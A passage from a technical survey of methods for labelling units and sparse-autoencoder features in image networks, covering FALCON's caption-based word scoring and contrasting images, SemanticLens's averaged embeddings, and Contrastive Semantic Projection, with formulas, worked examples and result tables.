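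A third option is to use a segmentation model that accepts any word, as La Rosa and Gilpin did to compute logical formulas without human masks. For a scene classifier, 100 participants rated how well the formulas matched each unit's active regions, and these formulas and ones based on human masks both scored 3.53 out of 5. For the strongest activations, however, the two kinds of formula shared only 56% of their concepts. Some differences were harmless, such as "CD player" versus "video player", but the model tended to label vertical tanks as arcade machines.

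The advantage was clearer for a bird classifier, for which no suitable human masks existed. Using annotated scene photographs instead produced labels such as "pool table", and participants rated the relevance of these formulas at 1.51, compared with 4.30 for formulas from machine-drawn masks on bird photographs. Adding a word to this system means segmenting the images again for the group of concepts it belongs to, which takes much more computation than adding a word in CLIP-Dissect.

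### Labelling very large sets of features

Speed matters most for sparse autoencoders. At the rates Oikarinen and Weng measured, CLIP-Dissect would take about an hour to label a dictionary of 65,536 features, and Network Dissection would take at least 67 hours. The hour is probably an overestimate, because the time to encode the images doesn't grow with the number of features. Even the faster search for logical formulas would take 78 days.

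With so many features, the activations can take more memory than the concept-activation matrix. Storing 65,536 activations for each of 50,000 images takes 13 GB at 32 bits. SoftWPMI needs only the order of each feature's top 100 images, which takes about 26 MB. Labelling is then a small part of the work. *From What to How* (2025) trained autoencoders with 30,000 features on several versions of CLIP. It lists training them and collecting embeddings and activations on ImageNet's training set as the compute-intensive tasks.

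Qin and colleagues avoid the image comparison because their features activate directly on words, but the words can suggest a narrower concept than the images do. One feature they call "British" activates on pictures of currency, buildings and food, while the words that activate it most are mainly city names.

Starting from a concept and looking for matching features can take less computation when someone needs only a few concepts. *ESSI* does this for an image generator, using masks from the segmentation model SAM 3 to compare feature activations inside and outside an object. Finding the features for one concept takes 27.8 trillion operations, compared with 56 and 250 quadrillion for two earlier methods. At that rate, all of Broden's 1,197 names would take about 33 quadrillion operations, fewer than either earlier method needs for one concept. The reduction comes mainly from not generating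 images during the search, since two other methods without that step take about as many operations as ESSI.

The features were nearly as useful as those from the most compute-intensive method. When the researchers suppressed them to remove an object from generated images, a score averaging successful removal and preservation of other objects was 0.83, compared with 0.85 for the more intensive method. The tests covered only 20 concepts, all of them objects, which segmentation models tend to handle well.

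## How FALCON draws words from captions and filters them

CLIP-Dissect needs a list of candidate words in advance and compares them with whole images. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced FALCON, which instead takes its words from web captions and crops each image to the region that activates the unit. FALCON then removes words that also describe contrasting images, which resemble the unit's top-activating images but activate it weakly. Kalibhat and colleagues used it mainly on the last layer before the classifier, in networks trained without class labels, such as SimCLR and DINO.

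### From activating images to captions

FALCON first scales the layer's output for each image to length 1. If $h_{ji}$ is the resulting activation of unit $i$ on probing image $j$, the unit's top images are those above a threshold $\alpha$:

$$T_i=\{j : h_{ji}>\alpha\}$$

The size of $T_i$ varies, whereas CLIP-Dissect's SoftWPMI always uses 100 images. FALCON skips any unit with 10 top images or fewer. The probing images are ImageNet's validation set.

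Next, FALCON applies GradCAM, which uses gradients to draw a heat map of the regions that contribute most to a chosen output, in this case the unit's activation. FALCON then crops each top image to the hottest region, which recovers some of the location information that CLIP-Dissect discards.

FALCON then uses CLIP (ViT-B/32) to compare each crop with the 400 million web captions in LAION-400M, and keeps the five captions with the highest cosine similarity. LAION supplies the caption embeddings, so FALCON doesn't have to compute them. Comparing one crop with all 400 million embeddings, each containing 512 numbers, still takes about 205 billion multiplications, whereas comparing it with 20,000 candidate words would take about 10 million. The crops also differ from unit to unit, so FALCON can't reuse one set of image embeddings for the whole network as CLIP-Dissect does.

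A captioning model would avoid the search. Kalibhat and colleagues tried BLIP-2, which writes its own captions, and asked people to choose the better explanation for each of 91 units. The raters chose the words from LAION captions 58.12% of the time and the words from BLIP-2 41.8%. Kalibhat and colleagues still consider BLIP-2 a practical alternative. They also argue for a caption collection because users can change it to suit the network. For a network trained on chest X-rays, they suggest radiology reports and a medical version of CLIP.

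### The Word Score

From the captions, FALCON extracts nouns, noun phrases, verbs and adjectives. It drops common function words, anything containing digits or special characters, and words such as "photo" and "background" that describe no particular content. Each remaining word $w$ gets a Word Score:

$$\text{Word Score}(w)=\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{q\in T_i}\max_p C^w_{q,p}$$

Here $C^w_{q,p}$ is the cosine similarity between crop $q$ and its $p$-th caption if that caption contains the word, and 0 otherwise. For each crop, FALCON finds the best-matching caption that contains the word, then averages these similarities over all the crops. Words that score above 0.08 pass.

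In this invented example with three crops, each cell gives the similarity of the best caption containing the word.

| Crop | "dog" | "komondor" | "sale" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Word Score | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

CLIP compares the image with the whole caption, not with each word. "Sale" gets 0.33 for the second crop because it is in a caption that fits well, perhaps from an advertisement for puppies. Averaging over the crops is the only protection against such irrelevant words. With captions that score around 0.33, a word has to appear for roughly a quarter of the crops for its average to reach 0.08, so one chance appearance among eleven or more crops does no harm. An irrelevant word that often accompanies such pictures on the web can still pass the filter.

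*LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* gives likely examples from a run of FALCON's official code on the output units of a ResNet-50. The top three words for the "scorpion" unit were "swatch", "carpet" and "iii". For the unit for "red-breasted merganser", a diving duck, they were "water", "baby" and "march". The code found the exact name for "harvestman", a relative of spiders, but ranked it below "people" and "person".

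### Removing words with contrasting images

A high Word Score shows that a word fits the top images, but not that it describes what the unit detects. If a unit detects corded fur and its top images are all white dogs, "white" and "dog" will score well whether or not the unit responds to either trait. FALCON therefore looks for images that the network represents in nearly the same way except in this unit's activation.

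It removes entry $i$ from the representation of each top image and averages what is left, which gives a vector $\mathbf{h}_\mu$. Writing $\mathbf{h}_{j,-i}$ for the representation of image $j$ without entry $i$, the contrasting images are

$$L_i=\{j : h_{ji}<\epsilon,\ \ \mathbf{h}_{j,-i}\cdot\mathbf{h}_\mu\ge\beta\}$$

The first condition requires low activation, where $\epsilon$ is the unit's mean activation over the probing images. The second requires similarity in everything else, with $\beta=0.7$, a value Kalibhat and colleagues chose by trial. FALCON then extracts words from the contrasting images in the same way but without cropping them, and deletes these words from the unit's list.

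Their main example is a unit in a SimCLR network whose top images show komondors, large white dogs with coats like mops.

| Word | Word Score | Found in the contrasting images |
|---|---|---|
| white | 0.37 | yes |
| dog | 0.30 | yes |
| shaggy | 0.29 | no |
| coat | 0.26 | no |
| komondor | 0.20 | no |
| corded | 0.16 | no |

The contrasting images include other white dogs, so FALCON removes "white" and "dog" and returns "shaggy, coat, komondor, corded". Without this step, "white" and "dog" would have ranked highest, although they are the least specific words. The breed name, "komondor", scores much lower than "white", probably because it appears in the captions of only about half the crops. Another unit responds to the side view of emergency vehicles. Its contrasting images show other vehicles, and the final words include "ambulance" and "side".

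SoftWPMI's prior also demotes general words, but it does so by comparing a unit with the other units in its layer. FALCON compares the unit's top images with other images, so the result doesn't depend on which units someone labels together. Both methods can drop a true word, such as "dog" for a unit that responds to komondors. The remaining words describe how the unit's images differ from similar ones, and a reader who sees only "shaggy, coat" might not realize that the images show dogs.

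The second condition can also leave FALCON with no contrasting images. Every representation has a length of at most 1, so its dot product with $\mathbf{h}_\mu$ can't exceed the length of $\mathbf{h}_\mu$. If the top images differ a lot from one another, their average $\mathbf{h}_\mu$ is short. No image can qualify once the length of $\mathbf{h}_\mu$ falls below 0.7, which happens when the average dot product between top images is below about 0.49. General words then stay on the list for the units whose images have the least in common. Kalibhat and colleagues show at least one case where they found no contrasting images.

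### Few units qualify on their own

Kalibhat and colleagues report that individual units explain less than 20% of the representation space. This figure is the share of units that pass the first step of the pipeline, meaning that more than 10 images activate them above $\alpha$. They set $\alpha$ separately for each network, at 16 standard deviations above the mean of all activations in the layer. The table gives results for ResNet-50 networks, which have 2,048 units in this layer.

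| Training method | $\alpha$ | Units that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 0.24 | 25.63% |
| SimCLR | 0.34 | 21.92% |
| MoCo | 0.34 | 17.70% |
| DINO | 0.14 | 16.66% |
| SimSiam | 0.32 | 8.00% |
| SwAV | 0.31 | 6.00% |
| Supervised (class labels) | 0.27 | 0.68% |

Two of the networks are in fact above 20%, and the supervised network has only 14 qualifying units.

The threshold is very strict. In a vector of 2,048 numbers with length 1, a typical entry is about 0.022, so an activation of 0.34 is some 15 times as large. A unit can respond reliably to one thing without ever exceeding the layer's other activations by that much. The gap between 0.68% for the supervised network and the 77.8% that Oikarinen and Weng found interpretable in an ImageNet ResNet-50 mostly reflects different definitions of "interpretable".

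The problem is clearer in output units, because their meanings are known. In the run described in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, FALCON labelled only 11 of the first 100 output units of ResNet-50, although each one stands for a single ImageNet class. In *CoSy*, FALCON found only 7 of 128 channels explainable in the second block of a ResNet-18, 5 of 256 in the third and 15 of 512 in the fourth. These were too few to compare FALCON with other methods on 50 random units per layer, so *CoSy* set the thresholds to zero.

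Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee that a unit has a clear meaning either. Kalibhat and colleagues found no visible theme in the images for some qualifying units. DINO unit 188, for example, responded strongly to both mushrooms and water towers.

### Groups of jointly active units

Such units are often easier to interpret in combination. In the same DINO network, unit 763 responds to fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals, while unit 1927 responds to rockets and morel mushrooms. Images that strongly activate both show only morels. Images that activate both unit 763 and unit 1007 show coral reef patterns. What each pair represents would not be easy to guess from the units' separate top images.

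To find these groups, FALCON goes through the probing images once:

1. For each image, it lists all the units above $\alpha$. This list is the image's group.
2. It collects the images that have exactly the same group, and keeps groups with more than 10 images.
3. It computes the average CLIP cosine similarity between the images of each group, and keeps groups above a second threshold, $\gamma$. *CoSy* gives its default value as 0.8.

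The labelling then works almost as before, except that the crop is the area where the heat maps of all the units in the group overlap, and the contrasting images must produce low activation in every unit in the group.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* criticises this as a combinatorial search, which seems a bit harsh. A layer of 2,048 units has about 2.1 million pairs, but the algorithm never tries them one by one. Each of the 50,000 images belongs to one group and a group needs at least 11 images, so at most 4,545 groups can remain. The requirement for identical lists is a bigger weakness. An image that activates units 763 and 1927 and barely activates a third goes into a different group from an image that activates only those two, so a small change in $\alpha$ can split a group or merge two.

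Most groups contain only one or two units, and the largest contain nine. Kalibhat and colleagues found 293 interpretable groups for SimCLR, 281 for BYOL and 91 for the supervised ResNet-50. FALCON extracted 676 different words from the SimCLR groups and 183 from the supervised network's groups. The most frequent words were nearly the same across models: "white", "head", "brown" and "face". The contrasting step is supposed to remove general words like these, but it removes a word only where the group's contrasting images show what the word describes.

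Kalibhat and colleagues conclude that groups explain a much larger part of the representation than single units do. They support this by counting groups, but don't report what share of the units or images the groups cover. A group's label also describes its units only when they are active together. For example, the label "morel" for units 763 and 1927 doesn't describe what unit 763 contributes on a picture of corals. Sparse autoencoders, which people now use more often for the same problem, represent each such combination of units as a single number that researchers can label directly.

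Labels for units and groups can help explain individual mistakes. Kalibhat and colleagues multiply each unit's activation by its weight for the predicted class and look up the words for the largest products. When a SimCLR-based classifier classified a photograph of geese as "wing", they concluded that it had represented the picture as more like an aircraft, possibly in part because of the sky. These explanations are limited by the coverage of the labels, because the unit with the largest product may not have one.

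### Carrying labels to another network

FALCON has to repeat its search through the captions for every network. Kalibhat and colleagues therefore also tried to transfer the labels from a network they had already labelled, the source, to one they hadn't, the target. They run the same images through both networks and train a matrix $Z$ that predicts the source's representations from the target's:

$$\min_Z\ \|Z^\top H_{target}-H_{source}\|^2$$

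where $H_{target}$ and $H_{source}$ hold the two networks' representations. Training takes only 10 passes over the data. Each source unit is then approximately a weighted sum of target units, and its words go to the target units with the largest weights. To count as large, a weight must be more than 4 standard deviations above the mean weight.

With SimCLR as the source and MoCo as the target, the komondor unit's words went to MoCo units 139 and 417, and the top images for these units matched the words. The words of a SimCLR unit for pineapples went to MoCo units 139 and 246, so unit 139 received both "komondor" and "pineapple". This makes sense if each label applies to the weighted sum of units, but it would be a mistake to read the label as the meaning of each unit in the sum.

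Kalibhat and colleagues support label transfer between networks with seven examples, which they checked by looking at the images. They don't measure how often a transferred label is correct. They also tested only two networks, both trained on ImageNet without labels and by similar methods, and leave for future work whether labels can transfer between networks trained on different kinds of pictures, such as paintings and sketches.

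### What the human studies measured

Kalibhat and colleagues tested FALCON's words with raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first study, raters saw a unit's cropped top images as Group A, its contrasting images as Group B, and the six words with the highest scores. Three raters judged each word. The instructions are a little unclear. According to the main text, raters selected words related to Group A and not Group B, but according to the caption of the results table, they selected unrelated words. The scoring rule fits the caption, because a word counted as relevant unless at least 65% of the raters, or two of the three, had selected it.

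The first two results columns give the published precision and recall for the top $K$ words. The last column follows from them, given that the percentages match a sample of 93 units.

| $K$ | Precision | Recall | Relevant words at rank $K$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.62% | 18.72% | 95% |
| 2 | 92.47% | 36.60% | 90% |
| 3 | 88.89% | 52.77% | 82% |
| 4 | 86.82% | 68.72% | 81% |
| 5 | 85.60% | 84.68% | 81% |
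| 6 | 84.23% | 100.00% | 77% |

Precision is the share of the top $K$ words that raters considered relevant, so they accepted 84.23% of all the words. This is a good result, and even the sixth word was usually acceptable. The recall figures mean very little because they count only the relevant words among the six that FALCON chose. Recall therefore has to reach 100% at the sixth word, however many good words FALCON missed. Random ordering of the six words would give 83.3% recall for the top five, almost the same as the reported 84.68%.

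Words that every rater accepted had an average CLIP score of 0.284, compared with 0.067 for words that every rater rejected. If these are Word Scores, many of the rejected words were below FALCON's cutoff of 0.08 and would not normally appear in a label.

The second study compared three methods on 115 units. Raters again saw both groups of images and chose the explanation that best described Group A but not Group B. They chose FALCON's explanation 86.40% of the time, MILAN's 13.47% and Network Dissection's 0.12%.

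The question heavily favours FALCON because FALCON optimises the same criterion. FALCON had used the same images to choose and delete its words, whereas MILAN and Network Dissection had no access to the contrasting images. If MILAN labelled the komondor unit "white dogs", it would lose under these instructions even though the description is true. The criterion is reasonable, since a label should separate images that activate a unit from images that don't. But a fair comparison would have used new images of both kinds, included units that FALCON can't label, and added CLIP-Dissect, which was already available, as a competitor.

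Neither study tested how the units respond to the words. *CoSy* raises this objection to human studies in general, because people who compare a label with a unit's most activating images judge only how well it fits those images, which are the extreme end of the unit's behaviour. FALCON has done much worse in tests that don't rely on human raters. With the thresholds at zero, its labels did about as well as chance on *CoSy*'s generated pictures. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) report an mpnet closeness of 0.22 for FALCON on ResNet-50's output units, compared with 0.45 for CLIP-Dissect with 3,000 common words.

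### Objections to cropping and deleting

Bai and colleagues object that FALCON relies on crops alone, which suits concepts that occupy one part of an image but misses those that depend on the whole. A crop of a stove, for instance, could come from a kitchen or a shop. They also point out that a set of words can't express what a sentence can. A reader can easily combine "shaggy, coat, komondor, corded" into one idea, but would struggle to do the same with "water, baby, march".

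The contrasting step has a more basic weakness, which *Contrastive Semantic Projection* calls brittleness. A word is either on the list or off it, so a partly relevant word disappears completely, and the remaining words may describe the unit less accurately. Suppose the 0.08 cutoff also decides which words count as present in the contrasting images. A word that scores 0.37 on the top images and 0.09 on the contrasting images is then deleted, even though its first score is about four times its second. If its second score were 0.07, it would stay and rank first. The same paper calls FALCON's thresholds highly sensitive to the choice of model and dataset, and the range from 0.68% to 25.63% of units under a single rule for $\alpha$ supports this.

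A softer rule subtracts a word's similarity to the contrasting images from its similarity to the top images. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* tests this rule as a stand-in for FALCON, with ImageNet-21k class names as candidate labels and contrasting images chosen by CLIP. It scores each label by the unit's average activation on generated pictures of that label, as a percentage of the unit's highest activation on the probing images.

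| Rule | ResNet-50 | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Top images only | 28.21% | 50.36% |
| Subtract the contrasting score | 29.56% | 53.44% |
| Remove the shared part from the embeddings | 34.39% | 57.21% |

Subtracting the scores helped a little, though on ResNet-50 the gain of 1.35 points is smaller than the standard error of either figure (1.88). Subtracting the average embedding of the contrasting images from that of the top images did slightly worse than subtracting the scores. Removing only the part that each top image's embedding shares with its contrasting image gave a larger gain.

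## Labelling from averaged image embeddings

The rule that did best in that comparison extends a simpler method called SemanticLens. Both methods turn a unit's top images into a single vector in CLIP's embedding space and compare it with the embeddings of candidate words.

### One vector per unit

Maximilian Dreyer, Jim Berend and colleagues introduced SemanticLens in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. It usually takes the 30 images that activate a unit most and crops each one to the region that matters for the unit. In convolutional networks, a technique called Concept Relevance Propagation finds this region by tracing the activation back to the pixels. An image encoder $\mathcal{F}$ then embeds the crops $\mathcal{E}_k$, and the unit's vector is their average:

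$$\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{E}_k}\mathcal{F}(x)$$

The label is the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with $\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_k$. If the image embeddings have length 1, this is the word with the highest average CLIP score over the crops. Unlike SoftWPMI, this rule uses no rank weights or prior.

For each unit, SemanticLens subtracts the score of an empty text template from every word's score. This lowers every score by the same amount, so it can't change which word scores highest. It does provide a cutoff, because a word that fits no better than the empty template is a poor label. If no word fits better, SemanticLens can leave the unit unlabelled.

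### Searching and comparing units

The main advantage of the average is that people can store and reuse it. To search a network, a user embeds a text or image query and looks for the units whose vectors are most similar. Dreyer and colleagues searched a ResNet-50 for "person", and the two best matches were a unit for hijabs and one for dark skin. The dark-skin unit contributes to the network's "steel drum" class, which may indicate a fairness problem. Other searches found units for watermarks and bioluminescence. Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute where the method was developed, offers an interactive demo.

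The vectors can also help show whether a classifier relies on misleading concepts. For the class "ox", Dreyer and colleagues wrote one list of valid concepts, such as curved horns, and one of misleading ones. Some of the units that contributed most to the class matched "palm tree", "cart" and "Indian person". As a check, they generated pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox. "Ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of them. This is good evidence that the labels identified something the network uses.

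A network can remain hard to fix even after a misleading unit is found. In a classifier for skin cancer, the same researchers found units for rulers, plasters and reddish skin, and removed 40 of the layer's 512 units. Adding a red tint to images still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%. Only retraining the network greatly reduced its sensitivity to these features.

Two units can be compared by the cosine similarity of their vectors, even if they belong to different networks, and this requires no candidate words. To compare a whole network $\mathcal{M}$ with another network $\mathcal{N}$, SemanticLens finds the best match in $\mathcal{N}$ for each unit in $\mathcal{M}$ and averages the similarities:

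$$S_{\mathcal{M}\to\mathcal{N}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{M}}\max_{j\in\mathcal{N}}\cos(\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_k,\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_j)$$

The score depends on the direction of comparison. If $\mathcal{N}$ has a counterpart for every unit in $\mathcal{M}$ and also has many other units, the score is high from $\mathcal{M}$ to $\mathcal{N}$ and lower in the other direction.

Similarities between average embeddings seem to reflect the similarities people see between images. In one study, participants saw three sets of images, two of them from the same unit, and had to find the odd one out. They succeeded 85.6% of the time, while choosing by average embedding was correct in over 97% of cases. But two units with similar images may have different functions. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes on a zebra and on a striped fish, which look alike but may be separate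 clues for a network that has to tell the animals apart.

### What the average blurs

Averaging image embeddings works poorly for a unit with two roles. For example, half of a unit's top images might show mushrooms and the other half water towers, as could happen with the DINO unit described earlier.

| Word | Mushroom images | Water tower images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mushroom" | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
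| "water tower" | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| "countryside" | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The label is "countryside", which describes neither role. If mushrooms made up 60% of the images, "mushroom" would score highest, at 0.236, and the label would leave out the second role.

SemanticLens includes a measure that can flag such units. To compute it, SemanticLens sorts the image embeddings into two clusters, averages each cluster and subtracts the cosine similarity of the two averages from 1. A high value suggests two roles, but the label stays the same unless someone splits the images and labels each group separately. Splitting by whole image may still be too coarse, since regions of the same image may show different concepts. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating a unit's roles, starts instead from the individual image regions that activate the unit most.

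The blurring may explain why SemanticLens did worse on some networks in Dreyer and colleagues' benchmark. They labelled 200 units in each of five networks using three word lists, and generated pictures of each word. A label scores 1 if its pictures activate the unit more than those of any other word on the list, and 0 if they activate it least. Averaged over the lists, SemanticLens scored 0.59 on two ResNets but 0.51 on three VGG networks, an older design. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.58 on both types. The researchers had found several units with multiple roles in VGG-16. They suspect that SoftWPMI's weights make CLIP-Dissect less sensitive to unclear images, and suggest using a weighted average in SemanticLens too.

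The wording of the text also affects the benchmark scores. Adding "a photograph of a" before each word raised the average score from 0.497 to 0.542 for SemanticLens, but only from 0.578 to 0.588 for CLIP-Dissect. CLIP-Dissect may gain less because SoftWPMI's prior already corrects for some of the words that CLIP scores too highly when they stand alone.

### Subtracting what a similar image shares

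*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (CSP), which Oussama Bouanani and colleagues published in April 2026, adds weights and contrasting images to SemanticLens. It addresses mislabelling caused by other objects in a unit's top images, which is a separate problem from units with two roles. For example, a unit may respond only to cartons, but if its top images show cats sitting in cartons, their average embedding may be closest to "cat".

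CSP first pairs each top image with a contrasting image. For the top image $\mathbf{x}_k^+$, it searches the probing images that activate the unit less than average and takes the one most similar to $\mathbf{x}_k^+$ according to CLIP:

$$\mathbf{x}_k^- = \underset{\mathbf{x}:\ a(\mathbf{x})<\mu}{\arg\max}\ \phi(\mathbf{x}_k^+)\cdot\phi(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\phi$ gives the CLIP embedding scaled to length 1, $a$ is the unit's activation, and $\mu$ is the mean activation over the probing images. For an image of a cat in a carton, the result might be an image of a similar cat on a sofa. Unlike FALCON, CSP always finds a partner, though the partner may not be a close match.

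Next, CSP subtracts from each top image's embedding the part that points in the same direction as its partner's:

$$\mathbf{v}_k(\gamma)=\phi(\mathbf{x}_k^+)-\gamma\,\big(\phi(\mathbf{x}_k^+)\cdot\phi(\mathbf{x}_k^-)\big)\,\phi(\mathbf{x}_k^-)$$

The strength $\gamma$ ranges from 0, which leaves the embedding unchanged, to 1, which removes the shared part completely.

In a two-dimensional example, let the first coordinate stand for "carton" and the second for "cat", so the embeddings of the two words are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The top image's embedding is (0.6, 0.8), and that of its partner, a cat without a carton, is (0, 1). Their dot product is 0.8, so CSP subtracts $\gamma\times0.8\times(0,1)$.

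| Strength | Adjusted vector | "carton" | "cat" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | cat |
| $\gamma=0.5$ | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 | carton |
| $\gamma=1$ | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | carton |

Any $\gamma$ above 0.25 is enough to change the label here.

Real concepts are rarely at right angles like this. Suppose the top image is a mixture $\alpha\mathbf{c}+\beta\mathbf{f}$ of the unit's concept $\mathbf{c}$ and an accompanying feature $\mathbf{f}$ of length 1, and the partner shows only $\mathbf{f}$. The formula then gives

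$$\mathbf{v}(\gamma)=\alpha\mathbf{c}+(1-\gamma)\beta\mathbf{f}-\gamma\alpha(\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f})\,\mathbf{f}$$

In the middle term, the accompanying feature shrinks as $\gamma$ grows, which is the purpose of the subtraction. The last term is a side effect. If the two concepts overlap, CSP also removes the part of $\mathbf{c}$ that resembles $\mathbf{f}$.

Finally, CSP adds up the adjusted vectors, weighting each by how strongly its top image activates the unit, and chooses the word $t$ with the highest score:

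$$\boldsymbol{\vartheta}(\gamma)=\sum_k a(\mathbf{x}_k^+)\,\mathbf{v}_k(\gamma),\qquad \text{label}=\arg\max_t\ \boldsymbol{\vartheta}(\gamma)\cdot\phi(t)$$

An image with an activation of 10 therefore counts twice as much as one with an activation of 5. The published formula marks the vectors in the sum with an undefined asterisk, which may mean they are first rescaled to length 1.

### Results on four models

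Bouanani and colleagues tested CSP on ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and two sparse autoencoders trained on a late layer of CLIP's image encoder. The Top-K autoencoder keeps only the 64 largest features active, and the standard one penalises the total size of the activations. They took the 200 units with the highest mean activation from each model, so the results may not apply to rarely active units. The candidate words were the ImageNet-21k class names, and each unit had 30 pairs of images.

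The first measure is the mean activation on generated pictures of the label, scaled as in the earlier comparison with FALCON's rule. Linear Explanations, one of the competing methods, describes a unit with a weighted list of concepts.

| Model | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens | Linear Explanations | CSP ($\gamma=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 36.16% | 35.29% | 34.63% | 37.13% |
| ResNet-50 | 31.06% | 28.21% | 30.98% | 34.39% |
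| Autoencoder (Top-K) | 53.21% | 50.36% | 53.68% | 57.21% |
| Autoencoder (standard) | 33.37% | 28.96% | 29.16% | 34.73% |
| Average | 38.45% | 35.71% | 37.11% | 40.87% |

CSP beats all three competitors on every model, and its lead over each is statistically significant when the units of all four models are pooled. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect is moderate, averaging 2.4 percentage points and only about 1 point on ResNet-101.

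One autoencoder feature shows where the gain can come from. Nearly all its top images contain spiders, and the other methods chose labels such as "spider" and "garden spider". The contrasting images showed spiders and insects without webs, and CSP chose "spider web". Pictures of webs activated the feature much more strongly, and one of its five most activating images shows a web with no spider.

CSP doesn't lead on the other two measures. It tied with Linear Explanations on the *CoSy* score, at 0.87. Linear Explanations led on the correlation, over real images, between the unit's activations and SigLIP's scores for the label, with 27.6% compared with 24.2% for CSP. This is unsurprising because Linear Explanations is fitted to activations across their whole range, while CSP uses only the strongest ones and their partners. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether a label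 should describe what activates a unit most or how it behaves on ordinary images.

On ResNet-50 the mean activation rose steadily up to a strength of $\gamma=1$, but on the Top-K autoencoder it peaked at 58.42% with $\gamma=0.9$. Going from 30 to 100 top images reduced CSP's score on ResNet-50 by 4%, compared with 14% for SemanticLens. Bouanani and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to CSP's activation weights, but they don't test the weights separately from the subtraction. Their results for $\gamma=0$ are identical to SemanticLens's, which suggests that those results were computed with the plain average.

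### Adding candidates written by a model

Bouanani and colleagues also used InternVL3, a language model that accepts images, to suggest three labels for each unit, and added these labels to the ImageNet-21k names. In one version, they gave the model a grid of the unit's nine top images and asked it to name what the images share. In the other, they also gave it a grid of their nine contrasting images and asked it to name what was present only in the first grid.

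Candidates from top images alone raised the mean activation across the labelling methods from 38.3% to 41.4%, an average relative gain of 8.01%. Candidates from both grids raised it to 42.3%, a gain of 10.26% over the same baseline, so most of the improvement came from having model-written candidates at all. The contrasting images raised CSP from 43.9% to 45.0%, but Linear Explanations stayed at about 40%.

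The second grid did make the suggestions more varied. In a separate test on 200 autoencoder features, the 600 suggestions included 390 different labels without contrasting images and 529 with them. For one feature whose top images showed women in many settings, the contrasting images showed mainly men, and the model's suggestions shifted from human activities to women. For all but one of the InternVL models tested, the contrasting images also improved the correlation between SigLIP's scores for the suggestions and the features' activations, by over 18% in the best case.

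### When subtraction removes too much

Contrasting images can make CSP's label worse than the one from the plain average. For one autoencoder feature, the other methods produced the correct label, "elephant". The contrasting images showed other animals in the same habitat, so full subtraction removed much of the "animal" content from the embedding. The closest label was then "elephant tree", which is a plant. This is the side effect in the formula above, since "elephant" and "animal" overlap. With $\gamma=0.5$, CSP produced "African elephant".

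The same problem affected a whole experiment on skin lesions. Bouanani and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a version of CLIP made for dermatology and labelled 64 of its features, using about 25,000 close-up images of skin. They added labels suggested by GPT-5.2 to a basic word list of only eight diagnoses. They had no suitable image generator, so they used only the correlation measure, and another dermatology model provided the scores.

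| Method | Eight diagnoses | With labels from top images | With labels from both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.49% | 22.84% | 22.88% |
| SemanticLens | 18.34% | 15.98% | 20.00% |
| Linear Explanations | 13.97% | 12.89% | 18.48% |
| CSP ($\gamma=1$) | 12.17% | 18.07% | 21.56% |
| CSP ($\gamma=0.5$) | 16.65% | 21.55% | 25.33% |

Full subtraction did worse than half subtraction with every list, and it did worst of all the methods with the eight diagnoses. The top images and their contrasting images had an average cosine similarity of 0.96. For a pair with this similarity, full subtraction shrinks an embedding of length 1 to $\sqrt{1-0.96^2}=0.28$. The remainder includes both the difference the unit responds to and every accidental difference between the two images. Half subtraction leaves a length of 0.56, most of it in the shared direction.

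With only the eight diagnoses in the list, even slight subtraction didn't help. CSP scored 18.19% at $\gamma=0.1$, just below SemanticLens. A list this short has few words for the fine differences that subtraction is meant to expose. Once the list included labels written from both sets of images, half subtraction gave the highest score in the experiment. It beat CLIP-Dissect by 2.45 points, only slightly more than the standard error of either score, so 64 features are too few to be confident that it is better.

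Individual features show what the extra labels can add. Several methods labelled one feature "trichoscopic close-up", after the imaging technique, but its contrasting images were taken the same way. Only CSP chose "longitudinal nail streaks". No dermatologist judged whether such labels are useful, and Bouanani and colleagues say that specialised fields need such evaluation. They do not settle how to choose $\gamma$ for a new network, but suggest calibrating it on held-out data.

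## Weighted lists of concepts for the whole activation range

CSP, like CLIP-Dissect, FALCON and SemanticLens, chooses its labels from the images that activate a unit most. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng found that these images account for only a small share of a unit's effect on the network. They therefore replaced the single label with a weighted list of concepts, which they fit to the unit's activations across their whole range.

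### How much of a unit's effect comes from its top images

Oikarinen and Weng switched off the units of a ResNet-50 one at a time by setting their activations to zero, and recorded what changed for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The impact of unit $k$ on an image $x_i$ combines two changes:

$$I_k(x_i)=\frac{\Delta\mathrm{Acc}_k(x_i)-\Delta L_k(x_i)}{2}$$

The first, $\Delta\mathrm{Acc}_k$, is the change in accuracy. An image scores 1 if the network classifies it correctly only with the unit, −1 if only without the unit, and 0 otherwise, and this score is divided by the number of images that the full network classifies correctly. The second, $\Delta L_k$, is the loss with the unit minus the loss without it, divided by the total loss over all images. The loss is high when the network gives the true class a low probability, so a positive impact means that the unit helps.

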